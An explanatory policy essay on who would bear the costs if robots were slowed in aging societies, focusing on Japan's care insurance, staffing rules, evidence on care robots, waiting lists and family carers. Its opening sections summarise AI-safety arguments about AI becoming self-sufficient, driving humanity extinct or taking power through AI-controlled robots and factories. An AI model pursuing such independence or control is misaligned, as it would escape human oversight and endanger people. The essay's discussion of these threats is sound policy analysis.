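# Who would bear the costs of slowing robots in aging societies, and their political weight

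## What would slowing robots mean, and how would its costs reach people?

Restraint on robots means any policy that slows the making, sale or use of robots to reduce the risks from advanced AI. Examples include a ban, a licensing requirement, a cap on numbers, a tax or a compulsory delay. The robots in question are mainly general-purpose ones, such as humanoids, which can move around and have hands capable of many different physical tasks. Some writers on AI safety think the world would be safer if these robots spread slowly, because people can still stop an AI that depends on them for physical work.

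Aging societies have reasons to want the same machines soon. A growing number of older people are frail, meaning they need regular help with daily tasks such as washing, eating or moving, while the supply of workers who could help them is shrinking. Care robots already do a little of this work. Most are devices such as bed sensors and lifting aids, but people hope general-purpose helpers will follow.

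Slowing those helpers would have costs, and the people or firms the law charges are not necessarily the ones who would bear them. If a government taxes robot makers, nursing homes or their residents may end up paying most of the tax. Economists use the word incidence to describe who is worse off once prices, wages, taxes and behaviour have all adjusted.

### Why some people want to slow robots

AI systems, however capable, run on things that people dig up, build and repair. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, calls a system that no longer depends on people "self-sufficient AI". It would have its own factories, mines, chip plants and robots, and could maintain itself and keep growing even if every human died. Cotra thinks an AI would need to be self-sufficient before it could drive humanity extinct, because until then it would be destroying its own support. The case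 for restraint follows from this view. If robots are what would make human labour unnecessary, having fewer of them would extend the time in which AI still needs people.

Estimates of how much time is at stake vary widely. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation between Cotra and the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra put self-sufficient AI at more likely than not within ten years. Lee's median was 50 years, with less than a 10% chance in the next 20 and a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens. They disagree mostly about robots' bodies. Cotra suspects that today's humanoids are of little use because their software is poor, and software is improving fast. Lee points to hands that lack human touch, to batteries and motors that wear out, and to a company whose sidewalk delivery robots seemed ready to be everywhere six years ago but still are not.

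The worry about speed comes from a different source, Forethought's May 2025 research note *The Industrial Explosion*. It describes three stages in what could happen as robots come to build the factories that build more robots. First, AI directs human workers, for example through cameras and earpieces, and makes them far more productive. Then robots replace the workers, and the whole system of machines can copy itself. Finally, very small machines do the building, perhaps doubling in number within days or weeks.

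Forethought roughly estimates that the stock of robots would double in about a year at the start of the robot stage. One calculation starts from American manufacturing, which each year produces value equal to about half of its physical capital. That implies a doubling in two years, which Forethought shortens because AI would run the equipment better and around the clock. The other assumes a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 to make and does $240,000 worth of manual work a year. It would pay for itself in five months, but new factories take time and money to build, which pushes the estimate back up towards a year. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years. Forethought expects growth to accelerate after the robot stage begins, with the pace doubling after one to five doublings of the robot stock.

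Forethought cares about the pace partly for military reasons and partly because many routes by which an AI could take power involve new physical infrastructure that the AI controls. Forethought presents all this as a rough note in which it has limited confidence. It also thinks cheap physical labour could relieve hunger and disease and give everyone the material comfort of today's very rich, and it therefore expects enormous pressure to go ahead.

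Another argument concerns reversibility. A company can withdraw a language model from its servers in an afternoon, but robots are spread across warehouses, hospitals and private homes, and someone may have to switch them off one by one. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are setting up a laboratory for the safety of physical AI, add that once machines do most of the work, workplaces are rebuilt around them and people lose the practical knowledge they would need to take it back. They propose research and adversarial testing as the remedy. They do not think the machines are a bad idea in themselves, and they list more independence for older and disabled people among the benefits.

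The safety case for slowing robots has gaps. Slowing them would not affect Forethought's first stage, which alone might raise physical output about tenfold with humans doing the physical work. A cap on humanoids would also not block a second path that Cotra sees to AI self-sufficiency, in which very intelligent systems direct laboratory work that leads to tiny, partly biological machines. Restraint could plausibly hold back the most visible path for a time and keep large numbers of people necessary. Lee thinks an AI-run economy would need at least tens of millions of people to keep going, while Cotra finds it plausible that thousands would be enough.

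### From a grip limit to a ban

*Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), from the American policy research organisation RAND, is the most careful treatment of actual restrictions. It focuses on national security rather than dependence on human labour. Vermeer and colleagues are concerned that hostile people, or a hostile AI, might take control of robots once they are everywhere. General-purpose robots carry more risk than specialised ones, such as robot vacuum cleaners, because whoever seizes them can do more with them. Vermeer and colleagues worry most about robots that combine high mobility, skilled hands and enough onboard computing power to run a human-level AI.

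They derive two rules of thumb from this. The first is that limits should depend on what the robot can do and where it works, so a floor cleaner needs almost no regulation in an office but should not be allowed in a military command centre. The second is that designers should give a machine only the abilities its job requires, so a robot that never has to pick anything up should not have hands. Regulators should ask for a justification when someone wants to add more abilities.

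Vermeer and colleagues think the benefits of robots outweigh the risks in most contexts, and they do not call for a general slowdown. They consider broad bans mostly neither desirable nor feasible. Governments would have to agree that a ban was needed, inspectors would have to check huge numbers of machines, and manufacturers could obey the wording while defeating the purpose. They also doubt that there is a complete "no regrets" option, a restriction on combinations of abilities that would cost the economy nothing. They list possible measures for discussion, some of them close to ordinary product safety rules, such as limiting the grip strength of elder-care robots so that they do not pinch the people they lift.

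Some proposals are milder. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) recommends compulsory testing and certification, and clearer rules on who is liable when a robot hurts someone. It also notes that robots could fill jobs in farming and manufacturing as working-age populations decline. Whether such rules count as restraint depends on their purpose and how burdensome they are. Certification would act as a delay if it took three years rather than three weeks.

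The form matters because each one sends its cost into the economy at a different point.

| Form of restraint | Example | Where the cost first appears |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on a combination of abilities | No human-level AI in the software that controls a mobile robot | Work that only such a robot could do stays with people |
| Limit on design | Lower speed, reach or grip strength | Each robot does less |
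| Testing and certification | Approval before sale | Higher prices and later arrival |
| Liability | The maker pays for harm | Higher prices, through insurance |
| Cap or licence | A fixed number of sales each year | Scarcity, and a profit for whoever holds the licences |
| Tax | A charge on each robot | Higher prices, with revenue for the state |
| Delay | No sales before a set date | Lost use until that date |

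A policy built on RAND's reasoning would leave most of today's care robots alone because they are highly specialised, as bed sensors are. It would be more likely to affect a future helper that can lift a person, cook and do the laundry. That robot would be general-purpose and would work beside vulnerable people, a setting where Vermeer and colleagues think even simple robots might need extra rules.

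### Old age and care insurance in Japan

Japan is the natural test case because it is the oldest large country and its government has spent years encouraging care robots. In September 2026 it had 36.24 million people aged 65 or older, 29.6% of the population, according to Xinhua's *Proportion of people aged 65 or older in Japan hits record high* (2026). About 21.68 million of them were 75 or older. The share of people over 65 is projected to be 34.8% in 2040. Italy and Germany come next among larger countries, at 25.6% and 24.2%, according to News On Japan's *Japan's Elderly Population Hits Record 29.6%* (2026).

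Since 2000, Japan has had long-term care insurance, a compulsory public scheme that pays for help with daily living. Germany and South Korea have similar schemes. In Japan, municipalities run the scheme. People who need help apply to their town hall, which assesses them and assigns one of seven levels of need. The level determines the maximum benefit, which for home care ranges from about ¥50,000 to ¥362,000 a month. Benefits are provided as services, never as cash. Everyone aged 65 or older is covered, and people aged 40 to 64 are covered for conditions linked to aging, such as terminal cancer or rheumatoid arthritis.

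In Japan, users of nursing care pay 10% of its cost, or 20 or 30% if their income is higher, up to a monthly maximum. Taxes cover half of the rest. Premiums from people aged 65 and over, mostly deducted from their pensions, cover 23%, and premiums from people aged 40 to 64 cover 27%, according to the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *Health and Welfare Services for the Elderly*. People under 40 pay taxes but no premiums. The system cost ¥11.9 trillion in fiscal 2024 and served 5.73 million people, according to P4H Network's *Japan’s nursing care costs surge to record ¥11.9 Trillion in fiscal 2024*.

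The state sets the scheme's fees and requires minimum staffing, and these two rules decide where a new cost can go. According to Ping and Oshio's *Long Term Care System Profile*, the health ministry draws up the list of services and their prices for the whole country. Nursing homes therefore cannot charge more than nearby homes, and compete on location and quality. Under the normal staffing standard, a residential facility needs at least one care worker or nurse for every three residents who require care. A rule change in 2024 lowered the minimum to 0.9 per three residents for certain facilities that use several kinds of technology, including monitoring, and meet safety conditions. Toyonaka City's *生産性向上に先進的に取り組む特定施設における人員配置基準の特例的な柔軟化* sets out these conditions in the health ministry's wording. They include proper rest breaks, regular equipment checks and staff on call for emergencies.

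Care workers are hard to find in Japan. *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector*, a working paper by Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues updated in May 2026, cites an official projection that the country will be short of 570,000 of them by 2040. Care has about twice as many job offers per applicant as the economy as a whole. Nursing homes that provide permanent care are 97% full on average. There will also be fewer people paying for each older person. Compared with 2000, when the long-term care insurance scheme began, Japan in 2040 will have 4.5 times as many people aged 85 or older, and a third as many people aged 40 to 64 for each person aged 75 or older.

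### How a cost moves from the law to a person

It is easiest to begin with robots in a free market. Suppose a certification rule adds ¥100,000 to the cost of supplying each one. Buyers will end up paying somewhat more than before, and sellers will keep somewhat less after meeting the new cost. Call the buyers' part *b* and the sellers' part *s*, so that

*b* + *s* = ¥100,000.

The split depends on how strongly each side reacts to price. Economists measure this with elasticity, the percentage by which the quantity changes when the price changes by 1%. Let *eD* be the size of that number for buyers and *eS* the size for sellers. Buyers cut their purchases in proportion to *eD* × *b*, and sellers cut their output in proportion to *eS* × *s*. The market settles where the two cuts match:

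*eD* × *b* = *eS* × *s*.

Putting the two equations together gives the buyers' share of the added cost:

*b* / ¥100,000 = *eS* / (*eS* + *eD*).

If *eS* is 2 and *eD* is 0.5, buyers bear 2/2.5, or 80%. They pay ¥80,000 more per robot and the makers absorb ¥20,000. The split is the same whichever side the law obliges to pay, because prices adjust. The side with fewer alternatives bears more of the cost. A robot maker can sell to warehouses or to another country instead. A care home full of bedridden residents has fewer alternatives, so *eD* is probably small in care and the buyers' share large.

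A tax on robots and a cap on their sales can raise prices by the same amount but benefit different groups. The state collects the money from a tax and could spend it on care. Under a cap, whoever holds the rights to sell robots keeps the extra money from the higher price, unless the state auctions those rights.

The formula is of little further use once the robot reaches a Japanese nursing home, because the home has paid ¥80,000 more and cannot raise its fee. Some prefectures subsidise care robots. In 2017 they typically paid half the price, up to ¥100,000 a machine, so a home already at that ceiling would pay the whole increase itself. It is unlikely to have much to spare, since a 2025 survey found about 40% of care providers running at a loss, according to *介護報酬改定で処遇改善の必要性明記 厚労省が基本的視点案を発表* (2026), an article in the Japanese welfare newspaper 福祉新聞. Nursing homes in the core of the system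 are also non-profit by law, so they have no shareholders to take the loss. The home may buy fewer robots, put off repairs, or offer less than before.

When workers are scarce, the staffing minimum limits how many residents a facility can take. A facility that can find only 27 full-time staff may house 81 people at one worker per three residents, or 90 at the relaxed ratio of 0.9 workers per three residents. If restraint kept out the equipment that qualifies a facility for the relaxed ratio, nine people would have to wait. Because fees are fixed, places go to whoever is next on the list rather than to the highest bidders, as they would in a free market, so the shortage lengthens waits instead of raising prices.

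The government could respond by relaxing the minimum anyway. In late 2026 the health ministry proposed letting one night worker cover two units in group homes for people with dementia, subject to safety conditions, but some members of its advisory council objected, according to 介護ニュースJoint's *認知症グループホーム、2ユニット1人夜勤を可能に 厚労省提案 安全確保など条件 審議会では反対意見も*. A lower minimum shortens the queue, but residents get less care. There is some evidence that this harms them physically. In surveys of more than 1,000 Japanese nursing homes, *Nursing Home Staffing and Quality* finds fewer pressure ulcers where there are more staff per resident, although this correlation doesn't establish cause.

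The fixed fees are next due for revision in 2027. In 福祉新聞's *〈新任部局長に聞く〉熊木正人厚労省老健局長 報酬改定「階段状」も視野* (2026), the new head of the ministry's bureau for the elderly called setting the official price properly an important responsibility. The official also raised the possibility of fees that rise in yearly steps, as doctors' fees now do. Until a revision, providers and residents bear the burden. If the state then raises fees to cover it, the burden moves to users, taxpayers and everyone who pays premiums.

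### Sixty hours in one town

In a hypothetical town, frail older people need 1,000 hours of care a day and paid staff supply 900. Robots would save staff 60 hours a day, which they could then spend on care, leaving a gap of 40 hours. If restraint keeps the robots out, the gap is 100 hours. Restraint therefore adds 60 hours to the gap, and this added shortage can reach people in four ways.

**Nobody gives the care.** Suppose the town has 500 frail people who each need two hours of care a day. If the 60 missing hours are spread evenly, each person loses about seven minutes, which might mean a hurried meal or a missed trip to the toilet; if they are concentrated, 30 people get no care at all. No public budget records this loss, and because the insurance pays nothing for hours that no one works, the town's spending on care may even look lower.

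**Relatives step in.** The care now gets done, but it takes up their time. Sixty hours a day is 21,900 hours a year, or about 11 full-time jobs. If each helper gives two hours a day, 30 people in the town lose part of their evening, or part of a working day and the pay for it. Because Japanese insurance gives no cash benefits, it pays none of them for this work.

**Contributions rise to pay more staff.** Going from 900 to 960 staff hours a day requires 6.7% more labour. If staff cost ¥2,000 an hour and each 1% rise in pay brings in 1% more hours, pay must rise by 6.7%, to about ¥2,133, and the town must give existing staff the same raise. The new hours cost ¥128,000 a day, and the raise for existing staff costs another ¥120,000. Nearly half of the ¥248,000 total therefore goes to existing care workers as higher pay, which is one reason slowing robots could benefit some people as well as harm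 others.

If every user pays the basic 10%, users would pay about ¥25,000 of that bill under Japan's rules. Taxes would cover about ¥112,000, premiums from people aged 65 and over about ¥51,000, and premiums from people aged 40 to 64 about ¥60,000. The net cost would be lower by whatever the town would have spent on the robots. A single town could not do this alone, since the ministry sets the fees nationally.

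**The town hires migrants.** Covering 60 hours of work a day, seven days a week, takes 10 or 11 people on 40-hour weeks. Hiring migrants eases the pressure to raise wages, so existing staff get a smaller raise than they otherwise would. The town pays for recruitment and language teaching, the migrants gain better-paid work, and the places they left have fewer nurses and carers. Japan has opened several visa routes for this purpose since 2008, but Ping and Oshio give a retention rate of only 40% for foreign care workers. At that rate, the town would have to recruit about 27 people to end up with 11.

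A real town would see some mixture of higher fees, more migrants, neglect and family care. Raising fees requires a decision by the ministry, and bringing in more migrants requires visas, recruiters and willing applicants. While those are under discussion, frail people by default go without care or rely on relatives, so the early burden of slowing robots would tend to fall on them and their families, even in a country that later meant to spread it more widely.

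The 60-hour figure is doubtful. Studies of how much time care robots save have given mixed results, and Japan's finance ministry advisers reported in November 2026 that surveys had found no statistically significant link between care technology and either productivity or pay. The fee rules seem to be part of the reason, because a home that adopts technology and then reorganises its staffing can lose certain bonus payments, which gives it a reason to keep things as they were. 福祉新聞's *介護報酬改定で実態に応じた適正化を 財政審が建議* (2026) reports that the advisers want to shrink those bonuses and relax their conditions. Without a change like this, part of the saving from robots would never reach residents or taxpayers, so slowing the robots would take less from them.

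### What a delay takes away

Most proposals for restraint would postpone robots rather than forbid them permanently, and a postponement costs much less than a ban. If robots start serving a town in 2038 instead of 2035, the town loses three years of service but still has that service in 2050. Counting everything care robots might do this century as the cost of a three-year delay therefore overstates that cost.

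The total loss from a delay depends on how quickly the robots reach full strength once it ends. Suppose robots would have saved the town 20 hours a day in their first year, 40 in their second and 60 from the third year on. If they work at full strength as soon as a three-year delay ends, the town loses 120 hours a day summed over the three years, or 43,800 hours in all. If it has to start again at 20 hours and build up, it loses another 21,900 hours over the next two years. Which case applies depends on what happens during the delay. If only sales are paused, laboratories can keep improving the robots and nursing homes can run trials. If research and trials stop too, the robots will be no better when the delay ends, and staff will never have used them.

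When a delay starts matters as much as how long it lasts. A delay that ends before anyone has built a useful care robot doesn't directly reduce care, though it may slow the learning needed to build one. Lee expects 10 to 20 years to pass between a humanoid prototype with all the relevant human abilities and a cheap, repairable machine in mass use. If Lee is right, a five-year restraint starting now would deprive frail people of very little help. It would also add little safety, since self-sufficient AI would be far off anyway. If Cotra is right, the restraint would deprive them of more help and add more safety, because the software that would let a robot run a mine would probably also let it help someone out of bed. It is therefore hard to argue consistently that restraint is urgent and that older people would lose nothing from it.

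A delay also affects a town differently from a person, because the town still gets its robots eventually. Eggleston and colleagues note that most people who enter one of Japan's special nursing homes stay for the rest of their lives. Some of them would die before a three-year delay ended.

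## What would frail older people lose?

Frail people are physically harmed when they miss hours of care week after week, though a single missed hour may only delay lunch. Researchers usually measure this harm by counting falls, pressure ulcers and the use of physical restraints, the straps and rails that keep a person in a bed or chair.

*Robots in Nursing Homes* (Malinsky, McNicoll and Gravenstein, 2025) reports that nursing homes house fewer than 5% of older adults but account for 20% of deaths from falls in that age group. Of older people who fall, 78% need help getting up, and lying on the floor for a long time can cause severe and lasting harm. Staff shortages during evenings, nights and weekends can delay that help.

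Pressure ulcers develop when someone stays in one position too long and the skin and tissue over a bone break down. Carers prevent many of them by turning people who cannot turn themselves. Ulcers bring pain, infection and a higher risk of death, according to *Nationwide Trends in Hospital-Acquired Pressure Ulcers, 2018–2024*. *The Association Between Pressure Ulcer Development and In‐Hospital Outcomes*, a study of South Korean hospitals, also linked ulcers to a higher risk of death and found more of them where there were fewer nurses. It adds that ulcers may partly reflect how vulnerable patients already were.

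Physical restraints raise the risk of delirium (sudden confusion) and post-traumatic stress, according to *Progress of nursing management for delirium in critically ill geriatric patients*. That evidence comes from hospitals, where nurses can sometimes use low beds and bed alarms instead of restraints. Loneliness is harder to measure, but the University of California, Davis (2026) describes long stretches of it among people with dementia in care homes, especially in the evening, when fewer staff are around.

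Frail people who stay at home face some of the same dangers with less help. Researchers in Japan warn in *A preliminary qualitative exploration of perceived barriers and facilitators* that pressure ulcers may be more likely at home than in hospital.

### Who is already waiting for care

In April 2025, 206,000 people in Japan with one of the three highest levels of need were waiting for a place in a special nursing home. The Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare counted 86,000 of them living at home. The nursing homes had about 577,000 residents, according to the ministry's insurance statistics, so more than one person was waiting for every three residents.

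Japan's queue for residential care, which held 253,000 people in 2022, is getting shorter. In Itabashi, a ward of Tokyo, the average wait for a place fell from 8.8 months in fiscal 2019 to 4.1 months in fiscal 2024, according to the ward's 2025 survey. Across Tokyo, the number of applicants fell by 13% in the three years to 2025, but the number of high-priority applicants with severe needs living at home fell by only 4%, to 2,888, according to the metropolitan government.

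Homes can also be short of staff even when the waiting list has shrunk. *2025 年度 特別養護老人ホームの人材確保に関する調査について* (溝川, 2026) reports that 64% of special nursing homes surveyed in late 2025 were short of workers. The average shortfall was 5.5 people, 1.9 more than a year earlier. Some of the unmet need is therefore among residents, whom the waiting list no longer counts.

In the United States, Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes, pays for help at home, but states can limit the number of places. In 2025, 41 states had waiting lists, according to *A Look at Waiting Lists for Medicaid Home- and Community-Based Services* by KFF, a health policy research organisation. Moses's *What Medicaid Cuts Could Mean for Home Care Workers and Family Caregivers* quotes KFF as putting the total at over 600,000 people on waiting lists or registers of interest.

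Most people on Medicaid waiting lists are not old. People with intellectual or developmental disabilities made up almost three-quarters of the lists in 2023, according to KFF's *Waiting for Care*. The average wait for programmes aimed at older people was 15 months in 2025, according to *Medicaid Waitlists*, a guide for applicants. The lists leave out people who get some help but too few hours of it.

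Robots can shorten a queue caused by a limited budget only if they make care cheaper and the state spends the savings on more places. They could help more directly where a shortage of workers causes the queue, as it partly does in Japan.

### What happened in 265 Japanese nursing homes

*Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, 2024; published in *Labour Economics* in 2025) provides the best evidence so far that robots already help frail people. The researchers surveyed Japanese nursing homes in early 2020 and again in 2022 about their robots, staff, other equipment, management and quality of care. The results draw on 265 homes that answered both surveys, according to *New Study Reveals Using Robots in Nursing Homes Correlates with Higher Employee Retention* in I Advance Senior Care.

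The homes had three kinds of robots, none of them general-purpose. Transfer robots, some free-standing and some wearable, help staff lift, turn and move residents. Mobility robots help residents get around, bathe and use the toilet. Monitoring and communication robots include bed sensors that alert staff when someone moves. The average home had 7.7 monitoring robots in 2020.

Nursing homes that adopted robots had fewer pressure ulcers and used physical restraints less, and monitoring robots were most strongly linked to both improvements. ITIF's *Robot Adoption in Nursing Homes Is Positively Correlated With Productivity* (2024), a summary by an American technology think tank, puts the reduction at 26% for pressure ulcers and 7% for falls at night. In a home where eight residents had ulcers, a 26% reduction would mean about two fewer. Staff also shifted some of their effort from tasks the robots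 took over to what Lee and colleagues call "human touch" tasks.

Mobility robots had a worse record. Lee and colleagues, writing for the Cato Institute, another think tank, report that these robots were associated with more falls. They suggest that vulnerable residents may face more risk when new technology helps them move about more.

These results are all associations, because nobody assigned the robots at random. A manager who buys bed sensors may also train staff better or notice sores earlier. Eggleston and colleagues, a team that overlaps with Lee's, found in separate data from 2017 that homes with robots were larger, more likely to have a human resources manager and more likely to be raising wages to keep staff. Lee and colleagues adjusted for size, management practices and location, but a survey cannot measure everything a good manager does.

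The 2017 study came closer to showing cause and effect. Some prefectures planned to subsidise many robots and others none, apparently for reasons unrelated to the quality of their nursing homes, so Eggleston and colleagues could compare homes that had a strong incentive to buy robots with homes that did not. But they used the comparison to study staffing and did not measure ulcers or physical restraints.

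The finding on physical restraints is probably more reliable than the one on pressure ulcers. Homes with robots also employed more people, and *Nursing Home Staffing and Quality* linked higher staffing to fewer pressure ulcers but found no such link with restraints. Extra staff could therefore explain the ulcer result, but they cannot easily explain why homes with robots restrain residents less. Sensors can explain it, because staff who get an alert when a resident leaves the bed have less reason to restrain that resident.

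It is unclear whether the robots shorten waiting lists. Lee and colleagues found that homes with monitoring and transfer robots cared for more residents but had longer waiting lists, perhaps because families preferred them. In the 2017 data, robots had no significant effect on the growth of a home's revenue. Eggleston and colleagues think this may be because the homes were almost full.

### Doubts about care robots

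Samantha Howe and Karol Florek argue in Social Europe's *Robots in social care* that robots in Japan have not saved labour overall. Howe works for the European Federation of Public Service Unions, which has an interest in protecting care workers' jobs. The two writers say staff have moved from looking after people to supervising machines, often at far greater expense, and that setting up a lifting robot may take more work than lifting the person without one. They think better digital record-keeping has done more for both staff and residents.

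Howe and Florek also describe three clinical studies of Paro, a robot seal that nursing homes have used for about 15 years. The studies, in Australia, Japan and Denmark, found no difference between Paro switched on and a comparable soft toy.

Researchers with no union ties have reached similar conclusions about robots meant for company or therapy. In *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies*, Kim and Jeon (2026) reviewed 34 randomised trials with 2,476 participants in 17 countries. Some trials involved children, and all the robots had a social function. Of the seven outcomes for which they combined results, only neuropsychiatric symptoms, a group of problems common in dementia, showed a statistically significant benefit. The effect was 0.44 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.84, and it lost significance in five of six checks that each left out a single trial.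 Quality of life, depression and agitation improved on average, but by amounts that chance could explain. Kim and Jeon conclude that the evidence does not yet support routine use.

Many homes that buy care robots hardly benefit from them. *Robotic Care Equipment Improves Communication between Care Recipient and Caregiver* cites research suggesting that about half of the Japanese facilities with robotic care equipment do not use it effectively. *Issues in applications of nursing care robots* describes a survey of 311 facilities, which found that 52.1% had adopted sliding boards, simple boards for shifting a person from bed to chair, and 2.7% wearable lifting suits. Nearly two-thirds lacked adequate manuals.

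Managers may also see more benefit than workers do. When Eggleston and colleagues surveyed more than 700 nursing home managers in 2020, 72% agreed that monitoring robots relieve workers' mental stress. In a government survey, 42% of workers who had used such robots said the robots reduced the psychological burden, and 32% said they visited residents' rooms less often.

Defenders of care robots can partly answer this by pointing out that Kim and Jeon's trials tested companions and excluded machines with no social function, so they provide little evidence about bed sensors or hoists. There is some evidence for lifting aids. In *Reduction of multiple-caregiver assistance* (2022), researchers put one Resyone, an electric bed that splits to form a wheelchair, into a Japanese nursing home, where 17 caregivers used it for more than 11 months. Fewer transfers then needed more than one caregiver.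 That helps a short-handed night shift, although a study of one bed in one home is very small. Hospitals that watch patients remotely have mostly reported fewer falls, typically by 28.5% to 48%, according to *Watching without walls*, but most of those studies compared a single site before and after remote monitoring began, with no control group.

Frail people can gain even when a robot saves no labour. If staff use the time saved on lifting to talk to residents, total hours stay the same but the residents are better off. Researchers who studied transfer equipment in Japanese care saw staff speak to residents more often, and both groups smiled more. Hours saved are the right measure for a finance ministry, but ulcers and physical restraints matter more to residents. The evidence that sensors reduce these is encouraging but still weak.

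### What robots can do at home

Most frail people live at home, where a general-purpose robot might eventually make the biggest difference. Trials there have so far tested much more modest help. In Durham, New Hampshire, a university laboratory is piloting a wheeled robot called Stretch 4 with Brenda and Brian Marquis, a couple who could not find enough home care workers. According to ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026), the robot rolls out of the hallway several times a day, asks Brian Marquis, who has dementia, whether he wants to exercise, and then plays an exercise video on its screen. It also reminds him to eat lunch, drink water and take his medicine.

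This may be valuable to Brenda Marquis, who cares for her husband from a motorised wheelchair, but it falls far short of washing him or lifting him off the floor. According to the same report, humanoids are far from useful in most homes and could endanger people with limited mobility by tripping and falling.

Studies of humanoid robots in care homes are just beginning. In May 2026 UC Davis announced a nurse-led project, which it calls the first long-term American study of humanoid robots in dementia care. The researchers want to know whether Abi, a companion robot, can start conversations or calm people while staff are busy.

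The newest robots run on foundation models, the large general-purpose AI systems behind today's chatbots, and they converse much better than Paro's generation. *Exploration of Foundation Model-Based Robots in Patient and Elderly Care* (2026) reviews what they have achieved. Most studies measured communication or participation, and did not show that people could do more for themselves or that their health improved. One of the clearer successes was a voice assistant that collects older people's reports of their symptoms and summarizes them for clinicians, a task that involves no physical work.

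Robots in laboratories today may be more capable than the ones in these studies, because researchers need months or years to recruit people, run a trial and publish it. But a government that slowed general-purpose robots in late 2026 would not take away physical help that trials have shown to work for frail people at home.

### Which machines would a limit catch?

How much frail older people would lose depends on what the law covers. The benefits with the best evidence come from bed sensors and lifting aids, and a law that limits only general-purpose robots could leave these unrestricted.

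A carelessly drafted cap could restrict robots that help frail older people. Japan's economy ministry defines a robot as something that can sense, decide and take physical action, as Eggleston and colleagues explain, and the government's official types of care robot include wearable lifting aids, toileting aids and bed monitors. A cap that used this definition would restrict these useful machines along with the worrying ones, while a rule along RAND's lines would mostly spare them.

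Under a well-drafted limit, frail older people would lose mostly future benefits, but the loss could still be large. A sensor can report a fall, but most older people who fall cannot get up unaided, and those who live alone have to wait for help to arrive. A robot that could safely lift them, or take them to the toilet at night, might let some people stay at home who would otherwise need a nursing home.

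Nobody can yet reliably estimate that benefit. There is reason to discount forecasts, because capable care robots have often ended up unused in cupboards. But that record is weaker evidence about a robot that could do many jobs without someone setting it up each time, since setup was a large part of what went wrong.

A slowdown could also benefit frail people. Mobility robots are already associated with more falls, and a humanoid that topples onto someone could seriously injure them. If regulators used the time to test robots around people who cannot get out of the way, some of those who waited would get a safer robot.

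### Five years in a nursing home

For a frail person, "later" may mean "never". Tokyo's special nursing homes had 54,104 places in April 2025 and had taken in 19,394 new residents over the previous fiscal year. If the homes stay full and their number of places is steady, the average stay is roughly the number of places divided by the number of people who enter each year:

54,104 / 19,394 = 2.8 years.

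In Sumida, another Tokyo ward, the average stay is almost the same, at 2.9 years, based on 888 places and 305 new residents. Most residents of these homes stay until they die. If the same proportion leaves every year, about *e*^(−*t*/2.8) of today's residents will still be there after *t* years, which is 17% after five years.

Whether the other five lose anything depends on when useful robots would have arrived. Let *L* be the number of years a frail person has left, *T* the number of years until robots would reach that person with no slowdown, and *D* the length of the delay. The years of robot help lost are

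min(*L*, *T* + *D*) − min(*L*, *T*),

where min means the smaller of the two numbers. For a five-year delay, this gives:

| Years of life left | Robots would have arrived in | Years of help without the delay | Years of help with the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 year | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 years | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 1 year | 11 | 6 |
| 12 | 6 years | 6 | 1 |

If robots are delayed, a person with three years left to live loses all the help robots would have given them, or loses nothing if the robots would have come too late anyway. Someone with twelve years left loses more years of help in total but still gets some at the end of their life.

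The table also helps identify who would lose from a delay. If Timothy B. Lee's slow timetable for humanoids is right, very few people now in nursing homes would lose anything from a five-year delay. The losers would mostly be people now in their sixties and seventies who are still well. If useful robots are only a year or two away, today's residents have much more to lose, and no later policy could compensate those who die during the delay.

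### Which frail people would lose most

People who live alone have the most to gain from a robot with hands, since nobody else is in the house to lift them or fetch help. In Hiroshima prefecture's 2025 survey, 1,213 of the 6,219 people who had applied to special nursing homes (19.5%) were living alone at home.

Poorer people also have greater needs and can afford less help. In the South Korean hospital study, patients on medical aid, the public scheme for the poor, had pressure ulcers more often than others. Of the 630 people waiting for a nursing home place in Itabashi in April 2025, 109 were priority cases living at home on low incomes. The argument that rural people would lose more is based more on common sense than on data. A care worker who drives 40 minutes between clients can see fewer of them, so a machine that stays in the house would save more time there.

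The first robots are not allocated according to need, however. In 2017, 26% of the Japanese nursing homes that Eggleston and colleagues studied had a robot of any kind, and these were the larger, better-managed homes. Prefectures gave subsidies to the homes that applied first, and the number of subsidised robots they planned per home ranged from none to more than one. Residents of the homes with robots were only slightly frailer, with 64% at the two highest levels of need compared with 62% in the other homes.

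Nursing homes could still bring robots to poor people sooner than private sales would. In Japan, nursing home fees are fixed and priority for a place depends partly on need, so a poor resident can benefit from a robot the home has bought. An older person living alone in a village would have to buy or rent one and find someone to repair it. Even if a humanoid cost $100,000 to produce, as Forethought assumes, that person would not be among the first customers.

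So a short delay would at first take little from many of the people who need robots most. They would lose more later if it also pushed back the date when robots became cheap. Suppose robots would reach rich households in 6 years and poor ones in 14 without a slowdown. A five-year delay that moved both dates would leave poor households waiting 19 years, and poor people who were frail between years 14 and 19 would go without. If a public scheme bought robots for poor households as soon as sales resumed, they might wait no longer than they would have anyway. Without such a scheme, early access can depend on chance. The Marquises, for example, got their robot after Brenda Marquis emailed a robotics professor at a nearby university.

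## What would unpaid family caregivers lose, and why mostly women?

When paid care runs short, relatives make up much of the difference, and they already provide most of the care older people get at home. In its 2025 survey of living conditions, Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare asked who mainly looks after people who qualify for long-term care insurance and live at home. The main carer was a relative in the same house in 46.1% of cases, a family member living elsewhere in 13.4%, and a care business in 16%. Most of the remaining households gave no answer.

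### How many caregivers there are

In October 2022, 6.29 million people in Japan were caring for a family member, and 3.95 million of them (63%) were women, according to the Statistics Bureau of Japan's *令和4年就業構造基本調査* (2023). Over the previous year, 106,000 people had left a job to care for or nurse someone, and three-quarters of them were women. Only 23,000 of the 106,000 were working again when surveyed.

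The amount of care these relatives provide varies widely. Among main carers who live with the person, about half told the health ministry that they help only when needed, while 15.8% provide care almost all day. That share rises to 54.2% when the person has the highest level of need. Nearly two-thirds of the all-day carers are husbands or wives, and many are old themselves. In 37.1% of households where a relative provides the care, both people are 75 or older, according to Nippon.com's *Elderly Caregivers Increasingly Common in Japanese Households*. Most carers of that age have no job to lose, so they mainly lose rest and health.

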